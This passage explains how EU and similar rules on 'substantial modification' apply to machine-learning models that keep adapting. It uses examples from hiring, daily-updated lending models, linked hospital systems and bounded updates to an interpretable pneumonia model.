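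The EU has a similar rule. A "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified in the first assessment do not count. CERRE explains that this exception can cover systems that keep learning, as long as they stay within the limits set at the start. Outside those limits, even routine changes raise the question of whether a new assessment is needed. If an employer retrains a hiring model on the last 12 months of applications, the model's accuracy for different demographic groups may change. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist may also change the risks, even if the code and training data stay the same.

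Some ways of adapting a model fit these rules better than others. A radiologist who corrects one concept score is overriding one output, which the EU rules on oversight provide for. An analyst who edits a curve can show exactly which predictions stay the same. That could save work, because CERRE notes that EU product guidance doesn't require new tests of aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. For a model that learns in context, a new table of past cases can change every prediction, and neither set of rules was written for that situation.

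A model that adapts in real time causes the most trouble, because a plan for changing a model works only if someone can test each change before it affects people. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether borrowers will default within two years, and updates it every day. By the time the first loan's outcome is final, the lender will have used about 730 versions. It can test each version on old loans, but it can't know whether the latest changes made predictions about new borrowers better or worse. To explain a refusal later, the lender also has to keep the exact version of the model that produced it.

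Approval of one system may not cover its effects on others. In a CERRE example, a hospital uses one model to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and that estimate determines how readily a second system raises an alarm on the ward. The first model's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. If some patients now fall into a lower risk class, the ward system will wait for worse readings before it alerts a nurse, even though nobody has changed that system.

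Limits on adaptation are easier to set when the model is readable. Suppose a hospital lets software adjust only the constant of its pneumonia GAM, by at most 0.3 in either direction. For the 78-year-old patient in the earlier example, updates could then never move the predicted risk from 21% to below 17% or above 27%. A regulator could work out the same range for every patient before approving the plan. The limit would not guarantee that an update was right, and it would stop the model from following a larger change in the true death rate.
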